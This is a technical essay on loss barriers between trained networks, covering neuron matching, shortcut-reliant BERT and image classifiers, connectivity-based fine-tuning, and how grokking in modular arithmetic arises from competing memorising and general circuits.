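Matching replaces a network with a reordered copy of itself, often far away in weight space, and the loss has exactly the same shape around the copy as around the original. Matching therefore does not help a network escape a bad local minimum, because all its reordered copies are in equally bad ones. Gradient descent cannot make the jump to a reordered copy, since it changes the weights a little at a time and the networks in between may be useless, as in the swap example.

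By contrast, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream gradually while the loss stays constant. The loss still wouldn't drive training to make this rotation, because it has no slope along the way.

If two networks had clearly different training losses, removing the barrier between them by matching their neurons would show that the worse one is not in a local minimum. Suppose their losses are 0.5 and 0.1, and the straight-line barrier after matching is exactly zero. The loss along the line then never exceeds a steady decrease from 0.5 to 0.1. One percent of the way along, it is at most 0.496, and it is below 0.5 for any smaller step too, so there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to the worse network. A network in a bad local minimum therefore has a barrier to every better network, whatever the order of the neurons.

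For example, no reordering of neurons could remove the straight-line barrier between one of Safran and Shamir's trapped student networks and a perfect copy of the teacher. This does not contradict the conjecture, which applies only above some unspecified width.

Matching experiments nearly always pair networks that reached about the same loss, so they do not run this test. They show that a high straight-line barrier between two ordinary training runs is no evidence that either is trapped, since much of the barrier can come from the order of the units, shrunken signals or overconfident comparisons of raw loss. They also make it less likely that wide image classifiers end up in many unrelated valleys separated by high walls.

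But the conjecture covers only the solutions that SGD usually finds. If every run stopped at the same kind of inferior solution, matching could remove all the barriers between their solutions, and the measurements would not reveal a better solution that no run had reached. For example, two networks that had memorised the same 30 sums in the same way, but with their units in a different order, would match perfectly even though neither had learned to add.

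## Models that score alike but rely on different cues

Matching experiments usually pair networks trained on the same images, without independently checking whether the two solve the task in the same way. Comparing models that score alike but rely on different cues tests more directly whether barriers correspond to differences in how models solve the task. Two studies from 2022 did this, one with text classifiers and one with image classifiers that could use a planted mark as a shortcut.

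### A hundred copies of one language model

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. All copies started from the same pretrained weights. Copies fine-tuned on the same task differed only in random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, for the first two tasks, the starting weights of the output layer.

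| Task | What the model decides | Models | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | HANS: pairs that share words but differ in meaning |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 100 | PAWS-QQP: questions with their words rearranged |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 48 | sentences from linguistics papers not used in training |

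"The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A model that relies on word overlap accepts both conclusions, because both contain "dog", "scared" and "cat". The main HANS score covers only pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, so a model that always relies on word overlap scores 0 percent and coin flipping scores 50 percent.

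The ordinary straight-line barrier can miss a bump, because the loss between two fine-tuned copies often dips below its value at the ends. Suppose the losses along the line are 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero, but between the second and fourth points there is a barrier of 0.05. Juneja and colleagues therefore take the largest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap:

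$$\text{CG}(a,b)=\max_{p,\,q\ \text{on the line from}\ a\ \text{to}\ b}B_{\text{line}}(p,q)$$

They computed it for every pair of models on ordinary test data and used it as a distance to sort the models into two clusters. The table shows the average scores. (F1 and MCC are accuracy measures that allow for classes of unequal size.)

| Task and score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
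| MNLI, ordinary accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, HANS word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, PAWS-QQP F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary MCC | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources, MCC | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The strongest evidence comes from MNLI, where the barriers, measured without any HANS data, picked out 12 models that all did badly on HANS. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The smaller CoLA cluster is a single model. Relative to the spread within the larger QQP cluster, the two QQP clusters differ more in their ordinary scores than on the diagnostic test.

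Both MNLI clusters use flawed methods, so the barrier between them does not separate shortcut users from models that understand the sentences. The larger cluster still scores only 30 percent, which is worse than coin flipping. The smaller cluster tends to do better on another part of HANS, which tests the assumption that any complete clause in the first sentence must be true. (From "If the dog barked, the cat ran", it does not follow that the dog barked.) Models in the larger cluster have apparently learned enough grammar to find the clause and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

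Curved paths of nearly constant ordinary loss were easy to find between the clusters, so the path barrier is small.

### A planted box

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models to rely on different cues. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class. A network can then identify the class from the box alone, and networks tend to do so because the box is easier to learn. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with and without the box. They then tested the networks on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box left in place but the photograph swapped for one of another class.

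"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" defines two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. A network trained on images in which a box's position indicates the class misclassifies most images when the box is misplaced. A network trained without boxes ignores the misplaced box, so the two are dissimilar.

The researchers found a barrier on the straight line between dissimilar networks, and matching neurons by their responses did not remove it. They found curved paths between the networks using the method of Garipov and colleagues, but the loss along each path stayed low only on the kind of images used to find it. Performance on other versions of the images changed along the path, as it must if the networks at the two ends use different cues.

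Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if a barrier remains on the straight line between them however their neurons are reordered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats a barrier between two checkpoints as a sign that their mechanisms differ. The conjecture does not hold for all networks. The two hand-built networks of Ainsworth and colleagues give identical outputs for every input, so they respond identically to every change in the input, yet a barrier remains under all four possible orders. The conjecture could still hold for networks found by SGD, which are the ones Lubana and colleagues have in mind.

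### Fine-tuning that leaves the cue in place

Lubana and colleagues tried to remove a network's reliance on the box by fine-tuning it on photographs without boxes for 100 passes through the data. At small and medium learning rates, the network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, it ignored the box, and a barrier separated it from the original. But large steps also tend to destroy what the network had learned before, so the result is close to training from scratch.

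Networks trained only on images with a box were an exception. They changed even at a small learning rate, because they had learned nothing about the photographs and had to learn them from scratch.

For their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), the researchers set aside 2,500 clean images and trained on the other 47,500, of which a chosen share had boxes. They then fine-tuned on the following loss:

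$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb E_t\big|1-L_{\text{box}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\,\theta_{\text{old}}\big)\big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|r_k^{\text{box}}-r_k^{\text{clean}}\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second deliberately creates a barrier between the new network $\theta$ and the old one by pushing the loss on box images towards 1 at points around the middle of the line between them. The third acts on the signals just before the output layer. For each of the $K$ classes, it pulls the average for box images, $r_k^{\text{box}}$, towards the average for clean images.

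The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10 when 60 percent of the training images had boxes. In the last column, accuracy means agreement with the box, so about 10 percent is ideal.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
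| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Someone who tested only on clean photographs would rate ordinary fine-tuning slightly above CBFT and miss that the network still follows the box.

The remedy works less well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. With cues on 90 percent of the training images, the repaired network still followed the cue on 46 percent of images with the wrong photograph. The barrier term also matters less on CIFAR-10 than the method's name implies. When Lubana and colleagues removed it, the figure in the last column rose only to 24.4 percent, far below the 83.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 the term was essential, since removing it raised the figure from 14.6 to 81.6 percent.

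A barrier also does not guarantee a better method. Another of their datasets joins each photograph to a picture of clothing that reveals its class. Without the third term, the network scored 74 percent when the clothing was absent and 40 percent when it matched the class, because it had learned to treat the clothing as evidence against the right class.

CBFT reaches its solution in 20 passes of ordinary gradient steps, although a barrier ends up on the straight line between the new network and the old one. The weights don't have to follow that line during training, so the barrier reflects a difference between the networks but didn't obstruct training.

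### Rules or distance

Suppose a classifier adds up two pieces of evidence, $z=as+cb$, where $s$ comes from the photograph and $b$ from the box. Each is +1 or −1, and $z$ should have the same sign as the label. If the photograph and box always agree, the loss depends only on $a+c$. The setting $a=3,\ c=0$ uses only the photograph and $a=0,\ c=3$ uses only the box, but every weighted average of the two settings has the same loss. Two models can therefore use different rules without a barrier between them, an exception Lubana and colleagues accept. There is a barrier between the two versions of the earlier network with swapped units, although both compute the same function, so without controls a barrier is weak evidence that two models use different rules.

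Lubana and colleagues prove a link between cues and barriers for networks with a single hidden layer whose outgoing weights are fixed at the same positive value. Along a straight line between two such networks, each unit's weighted sum for a given example changes steadily. If the sum goes from 1 to −1, the unit's output is 1 at the start and 0 at the end, but halfway it is 0 rather than the average of 0.5. Every unit that switches on or off causes a shortfall like this, and the shortfalls can't cancel because all the outgoing weights are positive. The network's output can therefore stay correct along the whole line only if no unit switches on or off for any example. They then argue that networks relying on cues of different complexity activate their units on different examples, however the units are ordered, so a barrier must separate them.

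This shows that certain differences in method cause barriers. Their conjecture was the converse, that barriers imply different methods, which this does not show. Real networks also have negative outgoing weights, which could let the shortfalls cancel.

Both groups first checked whether neuron order, rather than different cues, could explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons within each attention head of their BERT copies and found that the existing order was already the best. That is plausible for copies that share their starting weights, although Theus and colleagues later showed that transformers have symmetries this check leaves out. The check is weaker for the separately trained image classifiers. Jordan and colleagues showed that a blend of two ResNet-18s with matched neurons performs poorly until one rescales its activations. Lubana and colleagues describe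 no such correction, so one would expect a barrier between their networks even if both had learned the same rule.

Distance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the barriers. Under the approximate formula of Singh and colleagues, doubling the distance between two minima quadruples the barrier if the curvature stays the same. Juneja and colleagues report that plain distance between the weights also sorts their models into strong clusters and predicts their HANS scores. They argue that distance can't fully explain the barriers because the relation between the two differs within and between clusters. But they defined the clusters by barriers, which makes this comparison partly circular, and they concede that there is no sharp division. Their test of another alternative, that the shortcut models sit in sharper minima, is more convincing, since sharpness predicted HANS scores poorly.

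In the fine-tuning experiments with boxes, a larger learning rate changed the rule the network used, but it probably also moved the weights further. A fair test, which neither study reports, would compare pairs of networks whose weights are the same distance apart, some pairs using the same rule and others using different rules.

Results from other image classifiers suggest that distance alone does not determine the barrier. When Kiss and colleagues moved wide ResNet-20s in random directions by the distance to a matched partner, accuracy barely changed, but at five times that distance it collapsed. The direction towards another trained network is hardly random, so this rules out only the simplest version of the distance explanation. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found that simple networks whose weight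 vectors were nearly at right angles could be joined without a barrier, while deeper networks with much more similar weights could not. They also found that connected models tend to share more mistakes, which supports some link between barriers and behaviour.

The output layer's starting weights also affect the barriers between models. When Juneja and colleagues trained that layer first and the rest of BERT afterwards, the convexity gaps shrank dramatically and the clear clusters disappeared, but the HANS scores changed only slightly. Most of the barriers could therefore be removed while the models still relied on the shortcut.

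### Newer and larger models

No study appears to have repeated the clustering experiment on a current large language model. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that nearly all the work on how sentence-pair models respond to altered inputs predates instruction-tuned models, which are usually not trained on the specific task.

Later work has again found that BERT is sensitive to the random seed. *UNMASK* (2026) trained it with a method meant to discourage shortcuts, and runs with three different seeds scored 51, 75 and 37 percent on the word-overlap part of HANS. In RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size between fine-tuned copies but no clear clusters, and the copies scored much better on HANS. This suggests that better pretraining can remove a split between strategies without removing the barriers.

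Newer fine-tuned models often have small barriers or none:

- *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared two seeds of the same fine-tuning recipe for a text model. Accuracy dipped by 0.7 points along the line for one pair and showed no clear dip for the other.
- *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Barriers grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even in heavily overfitted models. (At 0.35, the typical probability of the right token is about 30 percent lower, so this is still noticeable.)
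- *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) blends a model trained to answer directly with one trained to reason at length, and the blends work well.

The last case shows that two models can behave in clearly different ways without a barrier between them. It is only indirectly relevant to shortcuts, because the two models do not use different cues to reach the same answer.

Results are mixed for models that were pretrained separately. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found low barriers for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and a much higher one for OLMo-7B. A high barrier is not inevitable at that size, although results for smaller language models might have suggested that it was. Seeds may also matter less in large models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*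 (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. But that finding is an average over ordinary text, on which the BERT copies also agreed.

Whether a barrier appears can also depend on the test data. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) blended CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with nine fine-tuned versions of itself. On unusual photographs, some blends failed and others did better than the models they came from.

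The older findings therefore hold for BERT and for image classifiers with planted cues. They don't show that a barrier between two models always means they use different methods, or that models with different methods always have a barrier between them.

### Trapped, or never corrected

Juneja and colleagues conclude that their clusters trap training runs. They compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster tended to drift towards the larger one, while those near its centre moved further in. A trap would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if nothing in the data pushed the models out. The runs lasted only three passes through the data, so they can't show what much longer training would do. On MNLI, models in the larger cluster get about one more ordinary example right in every 200, so relying on word overlap probably lowers accuracy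 on these examples only slightly.

The box experiments are a clearer case of a missing penalty. If fine-tuning the two-weight classifier starts at $a=1,\ c=3$ and uses clean images, which have no box, then $b=0$. The gradient for $c$ is proportional to $b$, so $c$ stays at 3 however long training continues. The weight on the photograph, $a$, can grow, but until it passes 3 a misleading box still determines the prediction. If boxes are instead added in random positions, half of them contradict the label. With $a$ held at 1, the cross-entropy loss then falls steadily from 1.07 at $c=3$ to 0.31 at $c=0$. The network was therefore not trapped, and a few examples that contradicted the cue would have been enough to reduce its reliance on the box.

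Real networks are not this simple, but none of the ordinary fine-tuning methods that Lubana and colleagues tried used images with misleading boxes, so the methods' failure does not show that a barrier was the cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) cites reports by other researchers that retraining only the last layer on suitable data can greatly reduce reliance on a misleading cue.

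*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) looked at what examples of this kind do when they are present from the start. It trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the right rule moves the second "is" to the front, and a cruder rule moves the first. On simpler sentences, both rules give the same question. Models trained only on sentences where the rules agree contained separate subnetworks for each rule, and the one for the crude rule survived throughout training. When the training data included sentences that fit only the right rule, the researchers could no longer find a subnetwork for the crude one. (These models learned from the mixed data from the beginning, so the experiment does not show that a finished shortcut model would recover.)

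In some larger models, a better solution seems to be close to the one training finds. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned language models on classification tasks and then removed the weaker components of the change in weights. On one dataset of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap caused by a misleading cue by up to a factor of five and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points, with no further training. This suggests that the fine-tuned models were not trapped far from better ones, but the method works on finished models and does not show that gradient descent would make the same change.

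A shortcut can slow down the learning of a better rule. With cross-entropy loss, each example's gradient on the correct answer's logit is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives that answer. If a cue raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, this gradient becomes 50 times smaller, and the example contributes little to learning anything else. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a task where the label depends on whether two features agree. When a simpler cue also predicts the label, a number of examples that would otherwise be enough to learn the rule is no longer enough. The effect resembles a plateau in the loss landscape more than a local minimum.

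### How close this comes to a semantic barrier

Gokhale's semantic barrier is a rise in fallibility, over all possible inputs, that a network must pass through during training. Juneja et al. and Lubana et al. measured loss and accuracy on chosen datasets along lines between trained models, and a training run need not follow those lines.

In the BERT results, whether a barrier appears depends on which loss is measured and which path is taken. Along straight lines between the two MNLI clusters, the ordinary loss peaked but the HANS loss did not. Along the curved paths, the HANS loss peaked while the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. This second pattern looks like a semantic barrier, since models partway along these paths get worse at unusual inputs with little change in ordinary loss. But the search for these paths did not use the HANS loss, so another path might avoid the peak.

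*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) comes closer to Gokhale's definition because it follows models during training, again with a grammatical rule competing against a cruder one based on word order. Every 2,000 steps, it tested each model on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Some runs settled on one rule. In others, accuracy on these sentences swung up and down while the training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. Those runs were switching back and forth between the rules, so any barrier between them did not stop the models from crossing it. Evidence of a semantic barrier would be a run that stays with the cruder rule even though the training data contradict that rule, and whose errors over the full range of sentences rise before it switches.

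## Arithmetic networks that memorise first and generalise later

Researchers can measure a model's errors over every problem in modular arithmetic, but not over every sentence of a grammar, because a grammar allows too many to list. Modular arithmetic works like a clock. On a clock with five hours, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 goes once around and leaves 2. Such a clock has only 25 pairs of numbers to add. A network that trains on some of these pairs can memorise their answers and guess the rest, or it can learn to add.

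Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered that a network can memorise its training examples first and generalise later. They trained a small transformer on half of all divisions modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. Within 1,000 steps the network got nearly all the training examples right. It barely generalised before about step 100,000, and accuracy on the held-out examples took nearly a million steps to catch up. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

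The late generalisation looks like an escape from a trap, and Gokhale explains it that way. On this account, the memorised table lies behind a semantic barrier, and the delay is the time the network needs to cross it. But the network might have been improving all along without any change in test accuracy. To tell which explanation was right, researchers had to identify the algorithms inside the network.

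### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs, using the whole training set at every step. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was set to 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, while test accuracy stayed low and then rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs.

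They then worked out how the finished network adds. On the five-hour clock, its method would find 3 + 4 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 72 degrees per hour. The 3 becomes 216 degrees and the 4 becomes 288.
2. Add the angles. The total is 504 degrees, which points the same way as 144.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. The answer 2 sits at 144 degrees and scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

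The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and adds angles with the identity $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. With 113 hours, one hour is only about 3 degrees, so the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by running several clocks at different speeds and adding up their scores:

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big)$$

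The main network uses $k$ values of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the $k=14$ clock but −0.990 on the $k=35$ clock.

These five frequencies account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The network did worse than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed them, and its loss fell by 70 percent when they removed everything else. Networks trained from other random seeds used different frequencies but the same method.

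### Progress that test accuracy hides

The general algorithm uses only a few key frequencies, while a memorised table should be spread over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this difference to track the two separately during training. They computed restricted loss with only the key frequencies, which shows how well the general algorithm would do by itself. They computed excluded loss on the training sums with the key frequencies removed, so it stays low for as long as the memorised table alone is enough to get those sums right.

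| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Building the general circuit | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Removing the memorised table | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building the general circuit and relying less on the table, but these changes did not show in the test loss. The sudden improvement came in the third phase, after the circuit had formed and while the table was disappearing.

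### What rises before generalisation

Gokhale's barrier is a rise in fallibility, which here is the cross-entropy loss added up over all 12,769 sums. Once the network has memorised the training sums, they add almost nothing to this total, so fallibility is roughly 8,900 times the test loss.

Test loss rises in both studies that Gokhale cites. In Nanda and colleagues' network, however, it rose during memorisation and then stayed flat while the general circuit formed, so the rise did not occur as the network left the memorised solution.

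In the division run of Power and colleagues, test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, long after the network had memorised the training examples. Growing confidence in wrong answers could cause this rise even if the network's way of computing answers stayed the same. Suppose a network adding modulo 113 gives one wrong answer a score $s$ and the other 112 answers a score of zero. Its loss on that sum is $\ln(e^s+112)$, so doubling every score from $s=5$ to $s=10$ raises the loss from 5.6 to 10.0, although the network still gives the same wrong answer. Raising the scores of correct answers lowers training loss even when every training answer is already right, and this run had no weight decay to limit the scores. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes a similar mismatch, in which training loss plotted against the size of the weights looks like an L and test loss looks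 like a U.

Gokhale defines a heuristic model by its probabilities, so a more confident table counts as a different model, and fallibility rises. This rise does not impede training, because training loss falls as confidence grows.

A barrier that held the network back would have to appear in the training loss or in the sum of that loss and the weight penalty. While the general circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues saw the training loss stay flat and the sum of squared weights fall smoothly. The weights then shrank sharply in the third phase. Training therefore went from the memorising network to the general one without a visible rise, so the path barrier between them must be close to zero. Their optimiser, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so it does not exactly minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty. Training also had no batch noise to carry the weights over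 a barrier, yet the runs from all five random seeds generalised.

Kataria found the same pattern in another type of network. In all 14 runs with a clear delay, the overall size of the weights fell steadily after memorisation, typically to 42 percent of its earlier value by the time the networks generalised.

### Two algorithms in one set of weights

In Gokhale's picture a network occupies one heuristic model at a time and hops to the next. But a network's scores are sums, and two circuits can contribute to them at once. Suppose the general circuit adds $g$ to the score of the right answer. The memorised table adds $m$ to the right answer on training sums and to some wrong answer on unseen sums. If $g+m$ stays at 20, the loss on training sums never changes, and the loss on an unseen sum is

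$$\ln\big(1+e^{m-g}+111\,e^{-g}\big)$$

| $g$ | $m$ | Training loss | Loss on unseen sums | Accuracy on unseen sums | General circuit alone | Table alone, training sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.0000002 | 20.0 | 0% | 4.7 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0000002 | 10.0 | 0% | 0.56 | 0.00003 |
| 9 | 11 | 0.0000002 | 2.1 | 0% | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.0000002 | 0.13 | 100% | 0.002 | 0.014 |
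| 20 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 100% | 0.0000002 | 4.7 |

The last two columns correspond to restricted and excluded loss. Accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent when $g$ overtakes $m$, although both change gradually. At $g=5$ the general circuit would already get every sum right by itself, but the memorised table outweighs it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the real networks similarly: "noise" from the memorised algorithm hampers the general one until the memorised table is gone.

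Each row counts as a heuristic model, and fallibility falls with each row, so this route has no semantic barrier. But the example is too simple in that its loss on unseen sums falls from the start, whereas the real network's loss on them stayed flat until the third phase.

The training loss is the same in every row, so it can't drive the shift. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay does. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first, and weight decay then shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the general one. In their simulation of two competing circuits, test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both circuits learned equally fast.

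This account can still contain a barrier. In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, so a circuit of strength $w$ needs squared weights proportional to $w^{2/\kappa}$. Suppose the circuits use separate weights and the table costs twice as much as the general circuit at equal strength. If the general circuit supplies a share $s$ of the total, the weight penalty is proportional to

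$$C(s)=s^{2/\kappa}+2(1-s)^{2/\kappa}$$

With two layers, $C$ falls steadily from 2 to 1 as $s$ grows. With three, it rises to 2.08 at $s=\tfrac19$ before falling to 1, so a network that relied on the table alone would have to cross a 4 percent barrier. The transformer has more than two layers of weights in a row, yet its squared weights never rose during the shift. Perhaps the general circuit did not start from zero. Nanda and colleagues speculate that random starting weights contain faint pieces of many circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. Real circuits may also share weights, which the formula ignores.

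A long delay doesn't require a barrier either. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, training with very weak weight decay has two stages. The weights first settle quickly, as if there were no decay. After a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, they drift along a set of zero-gradient points and shrink overall. In the earlier two-weight network, the squared weights add up to about 10,000 at $(100,\,0.01)$ and to 2 at $(1,1)$, so weight decay moves the network along the level curve from the first setting to the second.

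Under this theory, making weight decay ten times weaker makes the delay about ten times longer. In Kataria's experiments, the time to generalise grew by a factor of only about 4.4. However, those experiments used fairly strong decay, and the theorem describes the limit of very weak decay.

### The critical dataset size

Grokking depends heavily on the amount of training data. The networks of Nanda and colleagues generalised immediately when trained on 60 percent or more of the sums, but had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20 percent. Gokhale predicts a critical dataset size, as do Varma and colleagues, but for different reasons.

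In Gokhale's graph, the edges between algorithms depend on the data, and below the critical dataset size $D_c$ no path leads from memorising to generalising. In the efficiency account, each new example increases the weight penalty of the memorising lookup table, while the general circuit needs no change. Suppose the table adds one unit of penalty per example and the general circuit adds 1,000 units in total. Weight decay then favours the table below 1,000 examples and the general circuit above 1,000. Varma and colleagues tested the premise of this account with networks that used only one kind of circuit. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same output scores, but generalising networks did not.

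Waiting times do not distinguish the two accounts. Varma and colleagues give no formula, but their account could easily lead to Gokhale's formula, in which the wait is proportional to $1/(D-D_c)$. In the example where the general circuit needs 1,000 units, the table needs $D-1{,}000$ more units than the circuit. If strength moves to the general circuit at a rate proportional to that difference, the wait is proportional to $1/(D-1{,}000)$.

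The measurements do not agree on a single law. On a task with permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on about 25 to 30 percent of the data, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. The table compares this result with Gokhale's formula, using an invented threshold of 24 percent, and with Kataria's fitted law.

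| Law | From 30% to 29% of the data | From 26% to 25% | From 30% to 25% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gokhale, threshold at 24% | 20% longer | 100% longer | 6.0 times |
| Power and colleagues, 45% per point | 45% longer | 45% longer | 6.4 times |
| Kataria, $D^{-2.04}$ | 7% longer | 8% longer | 1.5 times |

Kataria fitted data shares from 30 to 97 percent on different tasks, so that law probably says little about what happens near the threshold.

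A much better test is to take a network that has already generalised and continue training it on a smaller dataset. Below the critical size, Gokhale's graph has no route between the two algorithms in either direction. Even if a route existed, the network's fallibility would have to rise from almost zero to a very high value, about 56,000 for a table of 1,000 sums with even guesses on the rest. The network should therefore stay general. On the efficiency account, however, the table is now the more efficient solution, so the network should go back to memorising.

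Varma and colleagues found that a network that has generalised can go back to memorising when it is trained further on a reduced dataset, and called this "ungrokking". Test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero when the dataset was smaller than a sharp threshold. As they had predicted, the threshold was practically the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. The same thing happened on other tasks. This is strong evidence against the idea that fallibility governs the hops between algorithms, because training took these networks from a nearly perfect algorithm to a very bad one.

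Their third new finding is less decisive. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83 percent. Others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A mixture of the two circuits would explain this, but so would an intermediate node in Gokhale's graph.

These runs do suggest that some apparent thresholds only reflect how long researchers were willing to wait. Varma and colleagues put the critical size below 1,500 sums, or 12 percent of the total for modulus 113. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20 percent had about 2,550 sums, so they might well have generalised eventually. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, also stopped at 40,000 epochs, and generalisation occurred in none of 16 runs with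 25 percent of the data, 11 of 16 with 30 percent and all 16 with 40 percent. (Differences in which sums they used for training may account for part of this.)

Kataria found that nearly all networks generalised when weight decay was 1 or more, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1, and conjectured that weak decay leaves the memorised solution stable. However, the runs ended after 150,000 steps, and weaker decay also slows generalisation, so many of the networks that failed may just have needed more training.

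### The case for a trap

The efficiency account has a serious gap because it depends on weight decay, which the million-step run of Power and colleagues did not use. Gokhale's account covers this run without any additions, since its hops need no weight penalty. Varma and colleagues concede that their efficiency account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser that finds general solutions with large weights and almost no delay, which is another difficulty for explanations based on weight size alone.

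Ersoy and Wiesner give the best demonstration that a trap can produce a grokking curve. They trained a linear network on only 25 examples, starting from a bad minimum in which it had learned one of two features. Training and test error both levelled off, with test error higher. After about 1,500 epochs the network escaped the minimum, and test error fell sharply towards training error. The barrier comes from the same mathematics as the 4 percent rise above. In a linear network with $L$ layers, the weight penalty on a feature of strength $a$ grows as $a^{2/L}$, which is very steep near zero when $L$ is 3 or more.

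This mechanism probably does not explain modular addition. The researchers deliberately placed their networks in the trap, and a linear network cannot memorise noisy examples the way a transformer can memorise sums. The escape also relied on batch noise. Using the whole training set in every step removes this noise, so their formula would give an infinite wait, yet the transformers of Nanda and colleagues generalised when trained this way.

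Traps may matter more near the critical dataset size where, according to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), memorising and generalising optima can coexist. Small learning rates tended to keep runs in the basin of the generalising solution, while large ones led to memorisation. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) describes the whole delay before generalisation as a stable equilibrium, which the network leaves only after enough variation has built up in its gradients. This account is hard to reconcile with the steady progress in restricted loss, at least for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied.

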